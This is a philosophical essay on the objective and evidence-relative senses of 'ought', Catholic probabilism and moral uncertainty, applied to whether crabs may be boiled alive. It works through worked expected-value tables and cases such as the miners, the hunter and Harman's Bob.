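The case also shows that she should not simply do whatever is most likely to be best. Each of the two risky drugs has a 50% chance of being the best and the safe drug has none, yet she should choose the safe drug.

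The miners case illustrates the same point with lives at stake. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes the case from Parfit, who credits a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Floodwater threatens ten miners, all in either shaft A or shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the right one, everybody lives. If they block the wrong one, all the water flows into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns.

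| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block shaft B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five people on average, while blocking neither is certain to save nine. The rescuers should block neither, even though they know that blocking the correct shaft would save all ten. Kolodny and MacFarlane expect most moral theories to agree, including ones that don't simply count lives.

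G. E. Moore, an early objectivist, held that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably best, even if it turns out not to be. That doesn't help the rescuers, who know that blocking neither shaft isn't best. Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that it helps in ordinary life either. A driver approaching a blind crossing on an empty country road can be almost sure that no car is coming. Speeding through is then very probably best, but the driver still shouldn't do it. If the worst that could happen were a splash from a puddle, the driver might as well speed, though the probabilities and the order of the outcomes from best to worst would be the same. They quote Allan Gibbard's explanation that the objective "ought" only ranks the options, while a choice under uncertainty also depends on *how much* better or worse the outcomes are.

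### The same kind of choice about crabs

A cook choosing between spiking a crab and boiling it alive isn't quite in Jill's position, since one of the two options is objectively right and the cook doesn't know which. A third option changes this. Suppose a minister can let kitchens keep boiling crabs alive, require them to stun the crabs first, or stop the trade altogether. The values in this table are invented and include both the benefit to people and any suffering of the crabs.

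| Policy | If crabs are sentient | If they are not | Expected value at a credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep boiling | −100 | 10 | −23 |
| Stun first | −5 | 8 | 4.1 |
| Stop the trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stunning crabs isn't the best option whether or not they are sentient. If they aren't, boiling them unstunned is best, because stunning is pointless trouble. If they are, stopping the trade is best, because stunned crabs may still suffer a little.

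To get the expected value of a policy, the minister multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. If the minister's credence that crabs are sentient is 0.3, the expected value of boiling is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23, and that of stunning is 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 8 = 4.1. So the minister should require stunning, assuming expected value is the right guide. A minister who instead chose the policy most likely to be best would allow boiling, which has a 70% chance of being best but by far the worst expected value.

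The minister can choose without defending a credence of exactly 0.3, which nobody could do. If *p* is the credence that crabs are sentient, stunning is better than boiling when *p* is above 2/97, or about 0.02, because −5*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is then greater than −100*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Stunning is better than stopping the trade when *p* is below 8/13, or about 0.62, because −5*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is then greater than zero. A minister who thinks crabs are probably not sentient, with a credence of 0.05, should therefore choose stunning, and so should one who thinks they probably are, with a credence of 0.6.

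The range depends on the other figures. Suppose stunning works badly, so that its value if crabs are sentient is −50 rather than −5. Stunning would then beat stopping the trade only if the minister's credence in crab sentience were below about 0.14, and at 0.3 the minister should stop the trade. Since Birch and colleagues weren't sure how well stunning works, research on stunners might matter as much as research on sentience.

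The table also illustrates Gibbard's point. If boiling a sentient crab were worth −6 instead of −100, every policy would keep its rank in both columns, but the expected value of boiling would rise to 5.2, the highest of any policy. A minister who knew only which policy was better in each case, and not by how much, couldn't make this decision.

Each step of one argument against any such compromise seems sound, but Kolodny and MacFarlane show that the same reasoning implies that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. The argument starts from two premises. If crabs suffer, we ought to stop the trade, and if they feel nothing, we ought to leave the cooks alone. Since they either suffer or feel nothing, either we ought to stop the trade or we ought to leave the cooks alone. Stunning them is therefore a mistake, according to the argument.

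Objectivists can accept the conclusion, since they think the compromise is never what we ought to do. Perspectivists have to reject at least one of the first two premises, and can accept only "If we *know* that crabs suffer, we ought to stop the trade" and its partner. Kolodny and MacFarlane count this against perspectivism, because people deciding what to do naturally say "If crabs suffer, we ought to stop the trade". They keep both premises and give up modus ponens, the rule of logic that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". They argue that the rule can fail for "ifs" of this sort, though most everyday uses of it are still sound. Whichever reply is right, the argument doesn't undermine the principle that suffering counts, because that principle leaves open what anybody ought to do.

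### The objectivist's defence

Objectivists still defend their view. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, by Graham, describes a case in which Chen could flip a light switch to help someone find her wallet. All Chen's evidence indicates that this would only turn on the light, but the switch is wired to a bomb that would kill twenty people. Many people have the intuition that Chen does nothing wrong if she flips it. An objectivist will say that she does act wrongly but is blameless, just as someone who mistakenly takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom violates the owner's rights without deserving indignation.

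On this view, giving the safe drug is wrong, but it would be monstrous of Jill to give either of the others. According to Mason, Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure as Jackson's and also insisted that the right thing to do is whatever would actually be best. An example alone can't refute someone who is willing to say that.

Kiesewetter thinks this defence doesn't solve the hard part of the problem, because objectivists still haven't explained how Jill could be guided to the one choice that everyone agrees is reasonable for her. Worse, objectivism seems to lead her to risk the patient's life. If she is rational, she will intend to do what she thinks she ought to do, and an objectivist Jill thinks she ought *not* to give the safe drug, because she can't give the cure without withholding it.

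Graham answers the first complaint with an analogy. Suppose a purely selfish person believes that their life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. This theory of what is good for a person doesn't mention evidence, yet the person can use it when the future is uncertain by working out how good each possible outcome would be and then applying a sensible theory of choice. Graham argues that a conscientious person could do the same with an objective theory of right and wrong. If the critic replies that the theory of choice is then guiding the decision, Graham points out that people need some logic to apply even an evidence-relative moral theory.

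That is a good reply, and the minister's table illustrates it, since its values for sentient and non-sentient crabs don't depend on anyone's evidence. But the table needs to show how bad each outcome is, and calling a policy wrong doesn't show that. So the objectivist has to say that wrongness comes in degrees. Graham says this, according to a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021). On Graham's view, a conscientious person would choose a safe option that is slightly wrong to avoid risking something much worse. This also answers Kiesewetter's second complaint, by denying that a conscientious Jill must refuse to do what she believes is wrong. On this view, the minister who requires stunning does something wrong on purpose, and is right to prefer it to the alternatives. This is a strange way to describe a sensible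 policy, but it is coherent.

Feldman also questions whether expected value is any more practical. Utilitarians often turn to it because critics complain that nobody can tell which act will in fact have the best results, but he argues that it doesn't answer this complaint well. A minister deciding how crabs should be treated might agree, since there is no agreed way to fill in the table. Mason quotes Feldman's later and much looser advice, which is to identify the acts that seem most nearly consistent with maximising utility where possible while avoiding "excessive risk of serious harm", and to do one of them. Someone who couldn't put a single number in the table could still follow that advice, and would probably stun the crabs.

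### Obligations that depend on evidence

The best-known alternative to objectivism is the Prospective View. In Zimmerman's final version, as Kiesewetter (2018) reports in *What kind of perspectivism?*, people ought to choose the best bet, given the values at stake and the evidence they have. The best bet may have no chance of being the best option. Zimmerman first states the view, in *Living with Uncertainty*, as the claim that people ought to do what is *probably* the best thing they can do, but he treats this as a rough first version, and the minister's table shows that it can't be quite right.

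Zimmerman's main argument starts from the premise that conscientious people don't knowingly do wrong. A conscientious Jill would give the safe drug, knowing that it isn't the best one. If objectivism were true, she would be knowingly doing wrong, so Zimmerman concludes that objectivism is false. Graham tries to block this argument by describing a conscientious person who accepts a small wrong to avoid the risk of a great one. Which of them is right depends on whether being conscientious means never doing what one thinks is wrong or caring about how wrong it is. The second seems at least as good a description of a decent person.

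Kiesewetter, who agrees with Zimmerman that obligations depend on evidence, thinks the argument applies only to some moral theories. It needs a safe option that falls between the best and the worst, so whatever makes acts right must come in degrees. It must also be something a person could be ignorant of. The Kantian test of whether everyone could act on a given principle fails the first condition because it gives only a yes or a no. Suffering meets both conditions, so the crab example works. But a strict rule against killing any sentient animal for food would allow no compromise, because stunning a sentient crab before boiling it still breaks the rule.

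Kiesewetter prefers to state perspectivism in terms of reasons. On his account, a fact can give a person a reason only if it is part of their evidence. Jill doesn't know which drug is the cure, so the fact that a particular drug is the cure gives her no reason to choose it. But her evidence does include the 50% risk that the drug will kill the patient, which gives her a strong reason not to choose it. He adds that it makes no sense to count both the hidden fact and the risk as reasons.

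This would mean that a crab's pain is at most a potential reason for the cook until there is adequate evidence of it, but that the realistic chance of pain gives the cook a reason now. The cook would then act on the principle about risk, and the principle about suffering would explain why that risk is worth avoiding. It would still be bad for the crab to suffer, whatever the cook knew.

Perspectivists have a version of Jill's problem too. Mason retells an example from Holly Smith in which someone knows that one of two acts is the best bet on the evidence and the other is terrible, but doesn't know which is which. A third act is acceptable but not great. A minister with a thousand pages of studies and an hour to decide could easily be in this position, knowing that a proper reading of the evidence would favour one of two extreme policies but not knowing which. The minister ought to choose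 a mild policy instead of the one the evidence favours, just as Jill ought not to try for the cure.

Mason therefore thinks it is a mistake to defend perspectivism by saying it can always guide us. She still accepts a modest version, on which the right act depends on what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances. Perfect rationality would be too much to ask of real people. A reasonable cook may well have heard that crabs might feel pain, but won't have worked out the probability that they do.

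### Advice from someone who knows more

Perspectivists have more trouble explaining advice. Suppose the rescuers conclude that they ought to block neither shaft, and then someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells them they ought to block shaft A. The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers and to be right. But if what the rescuers ought to do depends on their own evidence, their conclusion was already correct and the adviser is mistaken.

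Kolodny and MacFarlane object to the explanation that the rescuers were using the evidence-relative sense of "ought" and the adviser the objective one. If that were so, the two would not be disagreeing, and the adviser would have no reason to say "no". They also describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are, but knows that if both shafts stay open, a clay wall will collapse and all the water will end up in shaft B, while blocking shaft A guarantees that nine people survive. So the rescuers ought to block shaft A. This isn't the objective "ought", since blocking shaft A saves only nine wherever the miners are, and some other choice would save all ten. It isn't relative to the rescuers' evidence either, so a third sense would be needed, then a fourth for the next adviser, and so on. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion" of oughts.

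All advice about crabs is of this intermediate kind, because no adviser knows whether crabs suffer. A vet might tell a cook who uses ice to numb a crab that chilling may only stop it from moving, and that the cook ought to use a spike instead. The vet is correcting the cook on the basis of better evidence, even though the vet doesn't know whether the crab can suffer.

Kiesewetter's solution is that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available when it is time to *act*. The adviser can truly say "you ought to block shaft A" because the rescuers will have heard about the miners before they lay the sandbags. If the rescuers can't hear the adviser, or have good reason to distrust the adviser, they ought to block neither shaft. If they distrust the adviser for no good reason, they are ignoring evidence they have and ought to take the advice.

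Zimmerman has since suggested that when Jill asks for advice, she is asking what she would be obliged to do if she and her adviser both did as they should in the meantime. Kiesewetter tests this with an adviser who knows which drug is the cure but only shrugs. If the adviser had done as he should, Jill would know which drug to give, so on Zimmerman's reading the safe drug is the wrong answer to her question. But the adviser has told her nothing, and she should plainly give the safe drug. On Kiesewetter's own refined view, what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she would have if *she* did everything she had decisive reason to do, so an adviser's bad behaviour can't make the gamble obligatory.

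This seems the best account of advice that a perspectivist has offered, and it applies to crabs. No one available to advise a cook knows what crabs feel. A discovery in 2040 can't change what the cook ought to do tonight, but a cook planning next year's menu should allow for evidence that may turn up by then. Whether anyone has a duty to look for that evidence is a further question.

### Whether both senses are legitimate

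We could decline to choose, and say that Jill objectively ought to give the cure but, relative to her evidence, ought to give the safe drug. Zimmerman thinks this answer is useless to her. He imagines telling Jill that she ought to give one drug objectively, a second according to her beliefs and a third according to her evidence. She reasonably replies that she wants to know which of these oughts she ought to act on. Graham takes the opposite side but agrees that a conscientious person is asking only one question.

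Chappell disagrees with both. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* he uses the two senses of "ought" for different purposes. The objective "ought" picks out the most desirable decision, the one that a fully informed observer would hope to see. The evidence-relative "ought" picks out the wisest decision, and someone who departs from it has failed in some way as an agent. A conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, but decides what to do by looking at the evidence, because this offers the best prospect of getting more of what matters. He wonders whether anyone would deny either point.

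So Jill should act on the evidence-relative "ought". The objective "ought" describes what she would do if she knew more. In 1988, Parfit similarly held that objective rightness comes first in a moral theory, as its ideal, but has little practical importance.

Dorsey (2012), in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, also gives the objective sense of "ought" priority, but warns against a popular account of how it is connected to the subjective sense. On that account, what people ought to do given their beliefs is whatever they objectively ought to do if those beliefs are true. But the minister's beliefs may all be true, including the belief that stunning isn't objectively best, and the minister should still require stunning. Dorsey therefore looks for the connection in the reasons behind each "ought".

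Even certain knowledge about the objective "ought" can mislead. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, point out that the rescuers know that they objectively ought to block shaft A or objectively ought to block shaft B. Since blocking either one means blocking a shaft, they seem to know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, yet acting on this would be reckless. Chappell replies in *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) that the inference is bad. One way of blocking a shaft would be best, but it doesn't follow that things would go best if the rescuers blocked a shaft, because they might block the wrong one. Similarly, a minister who knows that some policy is better than stunning has no useful guidance until someone can identify that policy.

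Chappell also doubts that avoiding wrongdoing is the right thing to care about. Suppose a minister will probably bring in weaker protection for crabs than the job requires, and a court then removes the minister's power to protect them at all. The minister can no longer do wrong by protecting them too little. This should please someone who aimed to avoid wrongdoing, but it would dismay anyone who cared about the crabs. If that is right, the argument over which sense of "wrong" is the real one matters less than either side supposes, since a good person cares mainly about what happens to the crabs.

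### How a moral truth binds someone who lacks the facts

The two views still describe our situation differently. If objectivism is true and crabs suffer, it is already wrong for any cook who has a spike to boil a crab alive, but cooks can't be guided by that fact because they can't tell that it is true. Under objectivism, requiring stunning is wrong whether or not crabs suffer, so the minister can be sure that requiring it breaks a moral requirement, but should still require it.

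If perspectivism is true, the cook's obligations depend on the evidence available to the cook. A cook a century ago who had no reason to suspect that crabs feel did nothing wrong by boiling them, even if they suffered terribly. A cook today who knows of the evidence and has a spike, but boils crabs alive out of laziness, acts wrongly whatever crabs feel, at least if the chance of suffering is high enough to outweigh the small trouble of using the spike. New studies could strengthen or remove the obligation without any change in what crabs feel.

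That is still consistent with moral realism. The cook doesn't decide what the evidence supports or how much trouble it is worth taking to avoid a given risk of suffering, and every cook could be wrong about both.

Objectivists can say that this leaves something out. Dorsey imagines a court that convicts a man of murder on excellent evidence and learns years later that someone had framed him. The court made the right decision given what it knew, but most of us would still say that it did the wrong thing. If we learned that crabs had been in agony when we boiled them, we might say that we did the wrong thing too. A perspectivist can answer that we would be horrified at the suffering, and that we can be horrified even when nobody has acted wrongly. We would be just as horrified to learn that crabs suffer terribly in hot volcanic pools, where nobody put them.

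## Whether doubt about sentience is doubt about fact or doubt about morality

The rescuers don't know where the miners are, and Jill doesn't know which drug is the cure, but none of them is unsure about morality. The cook's doubt is harder to classify. "Crabs may matter" could express doubt about what happens inside a crab or about whether hurting one would be wrong. The difference matters because many philosophers accept that factual doubt changes what people ought to do but deny that moral doubt does. If they are right and the cook's doubt is moral, the cook can't defend the spike by reasoning as the rescuers do.

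### The hunter and the rules for acting in doubt

Catholic moral theologians worked on this problem for centuries. In their standard example, a hunter sees something move in the bushes and isn't sure whether it is a man or a deer. In another, a druggist has reason to think one of several similar bottles contains poison. The theologians agreed that the hunter may not shoot and the druggist may not dispense from any of the bottles.

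Catholic moral theologians were often more lenient when the doubt was about a rule than when it was about a fact. Mausbach, in *Catholic Moral Teaching*, gives the example of whether a dealer in curios may ask any price or only what an expert would say they are worth. Both opinions had respectable defenders. Theologians called an opinion "probable" if there were good reasons for it, even if there were better reasons against it, and they disagreed about when a probable opinion frees someone from a possible obligation.

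| Rule | Obligation more probable | About equal | Freedom more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Probabiliorism | Bound | Bound | Free |
| Equiprobabilism | Bound | Free | Free |
| Probabilism | Free, if there are solid reasons for freedom | Free | Free |

Probabilists relied on the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind. Mausbach reports one defence of this maxim, that a law binds people only after the lawgiver has properly announced it, and nobody has properly announced a law whose existence is in serious doubt. The Dominican Bartolomé de Medina defended probabilism in 1577, and Pascal later attacked the casuists who used it. In 1690 Pope Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, which forbade people to follow even the most probable opinion in favour of freedom. Alphonsus Liguori's compromise, equiprobabilism, became especially respectable after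 the Church made him a patron of moralists.

The hunter can't use the maxim, because he has no doubt about the law. He knows he must not kill people, and is unsure only whether this shot would kill one. Theologians called this a doubt of fact, as opposed to a doubt of law, which is about whether a law exists or what it covers. Some applied the lenient rules to certain doubts of fact, but not when a human life was at risk.

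The 1974 *Declaration on Abortion*, from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, expressly leaves open when an embryo receives a soul, but holds that even if there is doubt about whether the embryo is a person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder". In effect, it treats anyone considering an abortion like a hunter who must not shoot because the target might be a person.

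### Tauer on the early embryo

Tauer (1984), in *The Tradition of Probabilism and the Moral Status of the Early Embryo*, argues that the Congregation misapplied its own tradition. Since the Church had condemned the strictest rule for doubts of law, the Congregation's position made sense only if doubt about ensoulment was a doubt of fact. Tauer counts something as a fact only if observation could settle it, at least in principle. The hunter could walk over to the bushes, and the druggist could test the bottles. The tradition's other examples were similar, such as whether a liquid is really wine or whether a revolver's chamber is loaded, and she found none that depended on a metaphysical theory. Ensoulment fails this test because no observation could show when a soul arrives, and the Congregation itself said that nobody could prove the soul absent.

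It would be easy to conclude that Tauer simply reclassifies the doubt as one of law, but her claim is more careful. She calls it a *theoretical* doubt, meaning a doubt about a metaphysical theory that people use to explain what they observe. Taken by itself, it is neither a doubt of fact nor directly a doubt of law. She then gives three arguments that it is *equivalent* to a doubt of law when the question is how to treat embryos:

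1. Doubts of law are themselves doubts about theoretical claims, such as the claim that God forbids killing early embryos. Observation can't settle those either.
2. Ensoulment matters in this debate only because it would help determine what the law against killing covers. Doubts about the nature of angels are just as theoretical, but no such law depends on them.
3. If it is uncertain whether a subject exists at all, the subject's rights are uncertain too. She takes this principle from the moralist L. Rodrigo, whose view a colleague had discussed in connection with a fetus that was probably already dead.

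If the doubt is equivalent to a doubt of law, the lenient rules apply. Tauer thinks the reasons for denying that an early embryo has a soul are at least as good as the reasons for believing it does. For about two weeks an embryo can split into twins, and two embryos can fuse into one, but souls supposedly can't do either. So even equiprobabilism would permit some early abortions when there is an adequate reason.

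Tauer's second and third arguments may prove too much, because they also apply to the hunter. He cares what is in the bushes only because the law protects people, and he doesn't know whether anyone is there to have rights. Tauer could reply that the hunter is unsure about one particular thing, while the theologians are unsure about a whole kind of being, and that a law's scope is defined by kinds. She could add that Rodrigo lets people override uncertain rights only for a sufficient reason, and that wanting venison is not a sufficient reason.

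Thomas Wassmer, a Jesuit whom she discusses, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He accepted that doubt about ensoulment is factual but denied that people must always take the safer course when a life may be at stake. Moralists already allowed doctors to withdraw burdensome life support from an unconscious patient, for example, even if the patient had a remote chance of waking.

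Tauer also had to show that the Church had used the lenient rules for doubts of law when basic rights were at stake. Her evidence includes the castration of choirboys, which 32 popes accepted over 300 years, and various kinds of slavery. She agrees that the lenient opinion was wrong in both cases. The examples establish a precedent, but they are also a good reason to distrust the rule, since they show how easily people find solid-looking reasons for practices that benefit them.

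She uses animals to warn where the Congregation's reasoning leads. If the slightest chance that a being falls under the law against killing were enough to protect it, Catholics would have to spare dolphins, chimpanzees and wild game. She thinks the evidence for a rational soul is better in a grown dolphin than in a fertilised egg. She mentions Peter Singer, who would "give the pig the benefit of the doubt" because a taste for pork is not a serious reason to kill one. She allows that such arguments may have merit, but says she knows of no Catholic moralist who demands this much. One could also conclude that the moralists had been too careless about dolphins. Singer's argument doesn't require the slightest chance to be enough, because it also relies on how little the diner would give up.

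### Harman against moral caution

Among secular philosophers, Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives one of the best-known arguments for treating moral doubt differently from factual doubt. Her opponents, whom she calls "uncertaintists", think that what people ought to do, given their state of mind, depends partly on their credences in moral claims. Harman thinks it usually depends only on their non-moral beliefs and credences, together with whichever moral view is true.

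Barbara, a police officer and a bad shot, has promised to practise. She is 90% sure that the shooting range is empty, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is moving around behind the targets and would very likely be hit. She obviously shouldn't shoot.

Harman considers a case in which Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, Bob has a 10% credence that the speaker is right. The speaker hasn't challenged any of Bob's factual beliefs, including his belief that women drive as well as men. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, an uncertaintist, who thinks moral uncertainty affects how people should act, must say that Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused, even if she knew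 he was only being cautious.

On Harman's view, what matters in Barbara's case is that she might kill someone, and her belief that this would be wrong makes no difference. Bob already knows what he would be doing to Sue, and his 10% credence in a false morality doesn't make it any better.

Harman's main argument against the view that people ought to follow their moral credences is that it excuses people who are to blame. On that view, someone who is certain of a terrible morality ought to act on it, and so isn't to blame for doing so. Her example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Harman thinks Max is plainly to blame. A woman who poisons her husband with what she has every reason to believe is medicine is not to blame, because she doesn't know it is poison, whereas Max knows that he is killing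 innocent people. Harman holds that people are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about what in fact matters, and that Max's moral conviction is itself a way of caring too little.

Harman admits that the premise about Max is controversial. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that uncertaintists should use the *epistemic* probabilities of moral claims, roughly how likely the claims are on the evidence, rather than how likely a person thinks they are. On this view, Bob's 10% credence is no reason to break his promise if the speaker's arguments are worthless. Sepielli also distinguishes several orders of subjective rightness, so an act can be right relative to one set of a person's uncertainties and not another. He argues that even the version of uncertaintism Harman calls uninteresting is useful, because it identifies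 a person's best *try* at doing what there is objective reason to do.

Harman had already considered a move like the first one. She argued that if people can be justified in believing what those around them tell them about morality, Max might be justified in his beliefs, but he would still be to blame. This is a problem for Sepielli only if the evidence could make it certain that Max should kill innocent people, and it is hard to believe that it could for anyone who has heard the other side.

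MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) say in *Moral Uncertainty* that certainty alone is not an excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain that the Holocaust was right. But they think someone who has honestly considered the available evidence and arguments, and then acts cautiously, deserves no blame for failing to find the moral truth. They suggest judging people both by how well they act on their own moral beliefs and by whether those beliefs are correct. That seems right, and it lets us credit a person with bad values for being scrupulous while still faulting the values.

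Brian Weatherson sides with Harman. According to MacAskill and colleagues, he objects that people who avoid an act only because it might be wrong care about wrongness as such, which he considers a kind of fetish. He thinks they should care about whatever makes acts wrong, such as an animal's pain. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a conscientious person cares about both. Someone who discovers that an act is wrong should start to care about the features that make it wrong, and it is hard to see why a person who didn't mind acting wrongly would do so.

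Weatherson also compares morality with self-interest. A man knows he will not enjoy the pictures in a gallery, but thinks it unlikely but possible that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks the man makes no mistake if he walks straight home instead of going in. MacAskill and colleagues answer that visiting the gallery would take up his time, and that if he had two equally easy routes home and only one went past beautiful buildings, it would make sense to choose that one.

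Brian Hedden also sides with Harman. In a 2016 paper he argued that no important sense of "ought" depends on a person's uncertainty about fundamental moral truths. The best-developed alternative weighs the verdicts of rival moral theories by how probable each theory is, and Hedden argued that it has no good way to compare the stakes in one theory with those in another.

### The case for moral caution

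In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) starts from the point that people can know all the relevant facts and still be terribly wrong about morality. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", had captained a slave ship. When he later argued against the trade, he appealed to cruelties he had seen while still taking part in it.

In one of Moller's examples, Frank, the dean of a medical school, can carry out some research in two ways. Plan A would save him a little paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure that plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to look into it and chooses plan A. That seems wrong even if the other six are probably right.

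Harman could accept this verdict without giving up her view. She describes a woman who trusts an adviser's moral judgment and learns that the adviser has a 10% credence that pressing a button is gravely wrong. The woman should infer that pressing it might kill or injure someone. That factual risk is a reason not to press it. The worried members of Frank's committee may give him similar evidence about plan A.

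Moller recognises that Frank's case is unusual, and adds another in which the agent knows the facts. If Sally conceives now, her child will be severely disabled but will have a life worth living. If she waits a month, she will have a different child, who will be healthy. Conceiving now would be slightly more convenient, and Sally thinks it is probably permissible because it would harm nobody. But she suspects that it may be deeply wrong for some other reason. Moller thinks this suspicion gives her a reason to wait.

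I think most people will agree with Moller about Sally and with Harman about Bob. The obvious difference is that Sally's worry is reasonable, while the speaker's view of women is not. That fits Sepielli's proposal better than it fits the claim that moral doubt never counts.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example closer to the question of animals. A doctor has one dose of a drug for two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and if they share it, each will have 49. The doctor knows all this, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all.

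| Action | Chimpanzee's welfare doesn't count | It counts fully | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Treat only the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Sharing isn't the best option on either moral view, but it has the highest expected value, and the authors think doing anything else would be reckless. The doctor's problem is like Jill's, except that the doctor's doubt is entirely moral. On Harman's view, the doctor ought to do whatever the true moral view recommends given these facts, even though the doctor can't tell which view is true. That should trouble anyone who rejected objectivism because it couldn't guide Jill.

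Moller thinks moral risk gives people a reason to avoid an act, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Whether they do depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much the person would give up by avoiding it, how far the person is responsible for having to choose, and whether the alternative is morally risky too. Most of these factors count against boiling a crab alive. The cook would give up very little by spiking it first, the cook chose to serve crab, and hardly anyone thinks spiking a crab first is worse than boiling it alive. Alexander Guerrero defends a stricter principle than Moller's about killing beings that may matter morally.

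### Why one moral doubt can't be treated alone

Moller thought that vegetarianism passed the last of these tests easily, because no moral view seems to forbid avoiding meat. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns that philosophers have drawn such conclusions too simply, partly because one moral doubt interacts with others. MacAskill and colleagues point out in their book that buying beef leads farmers to raise more cattle. If those cattle have fairly good lives, and it is good to add good lives to the world, it may be wrong *not* to buy beef. A restricted diet may also use up money that could go to charity. By their calculation, a diet costing an extra $1.53 a week for forty years would use up about as much money as saving a life in a poor country, on a 2016 estimate.

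The interactions can also support caution. A person who takes a 10% credence in animal rights seriously must also take seriously their credences about distant strangers, future people and the environment. The paper concludes that nobody can settle whether eating meat is fine without deciding how plausible all these views are.

The second difficulty is the one that worried Hedden. Suppose ordinary morality gives an animal's welfare one ten-thousandth of the weight of a person's. A diner who is unsure whether animals and people count equally could imagine equality in two ways, with animals counting 10,000 times more than ordinary morality supposes or people counting 10,000 times less. With the book's deliberately crude figures, eating chicken is worth 99 on ordinary morality and a vegetarian meal is worth 10. If animals count for more, chicken is worth −9,900 and the vegetarian meal is still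 worth 10. If people count for less, chicken is worth −0.99 and the vegetarian meal 0.001.

A diner who maximises expected value should then give up chicken once their credence in equality reaches about 0.9% if equality raises the weight of animals, but only once it reaches about 98.9% if equality lowers the weight of people. The facts about chickens are the same either way. Barbara doesn't have this problem, since she can use a single moral view to compare how bad it would be to shoot a cleaner with how bad it would be to miss her practice.

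Choosing between boiling a crab and spiking it avoids most of the interactions. The cook has one crab either way, so the choice doesn't affect how many crabs will live, and spiking it takes too little time to keep the cook from helping anyone else. The minister considering a ban on the trade has a harder decision, because a ban would affect people's incomes and what they eat instead of crab.

### Three doubts about a crab

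A cook may be unsure about a crab's nerves and behaviour, about which theory of consciousness is true, or about whether consciousness is what matters morally. The Catholic rule about risking life was meant for human beings, so applying it to crabs extends it.

| What the cook doubts | Catholic rules, as Tauer reads them | Harman | Moller, and MacAskill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerves and behaviour | Take the safer course | The doubt counts | The doubt counts |
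| Which theory of consciousness is true | Arguably free to follow a solid opinion | The doubt counts if it is non-moral | The doubt counts |
| Whether consciousness is what matters | Free to follow a solid opinion | The doubt usually doesn't count | The doubt counts |

Doubts about nerves and behaviour are the easiest to classify as doubts about fact. Scientists could find out, for example, whether an injured crab will seek out a painkiller. A cook who is unsure about such things is in much the same position as Barbara or the hunter, and nobody in this debate thinks the cook may ignore the doubt just because the answer isn't known yet.

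Whether consciousness matters is a moral question. A cook might be sure that crabs feel pain and still wonder whether only rational beings count. Someone else might wonder whether a being without feelings could count, as François Kammerer does when he argues against making consciousness the test of what counts. Harman and the probabilists both deny that such doubt calls for caution. A probabilist thinks the doubt can free the cook from an obligation. Harman thinks it makes no moral difference, so if a crab's pain does matter, a cook who knows that crabs feel pain but doubts that it matters has no excuse.

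Doubt about theories of consciousness is the hardest to classify. It looks theoretical by Tauer's test, like doubt about ensoulment, since it isn't clear that any observation could settle it. Her principle about uncertain subjects also seems to fit, because the cook doesn't know whether the crab is a subject that can suffer. If her argument applies here, a cook with solid reasons for thinking that crabs feel nothing could boil them with a clear conscience.

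I don't think Tauer's reasoning carries over very well to crabs. She treats whether an unconscious patient will regain consciousness as a question of fact, because people can wait and see. A crab's pain, if there is any, would also be an event in the world, with a beginning and an end. Unlike the crab, the patient can tell us what happened, but it would be odd if pain stopped being a matter of fact in animals that can't talk. Her second argument also fits crabs badly, because scientists want to know which animals are conscious whether or not any moral rule depends on the answer.

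Moller groups moral beliefs with "related metaphysical beliefs" when he discusses the risk of error. One reason is that a major argument against abortion depends on whether a fetus is the same individual as the later child, which is a question about personal identity. He also points out that facts about what a fetus is can't show that killing it is wrong without a moral principle. Facts about crabs also need a moral principle to show that harming them is wrong, but the principle that suffering counts is far less controversial than any principle about killing fetuses, so most of the doubt about crabs is about whether they suffer. Moller doesn't need to separate moral from metaphysical error, since he thinks people should take both seriously.

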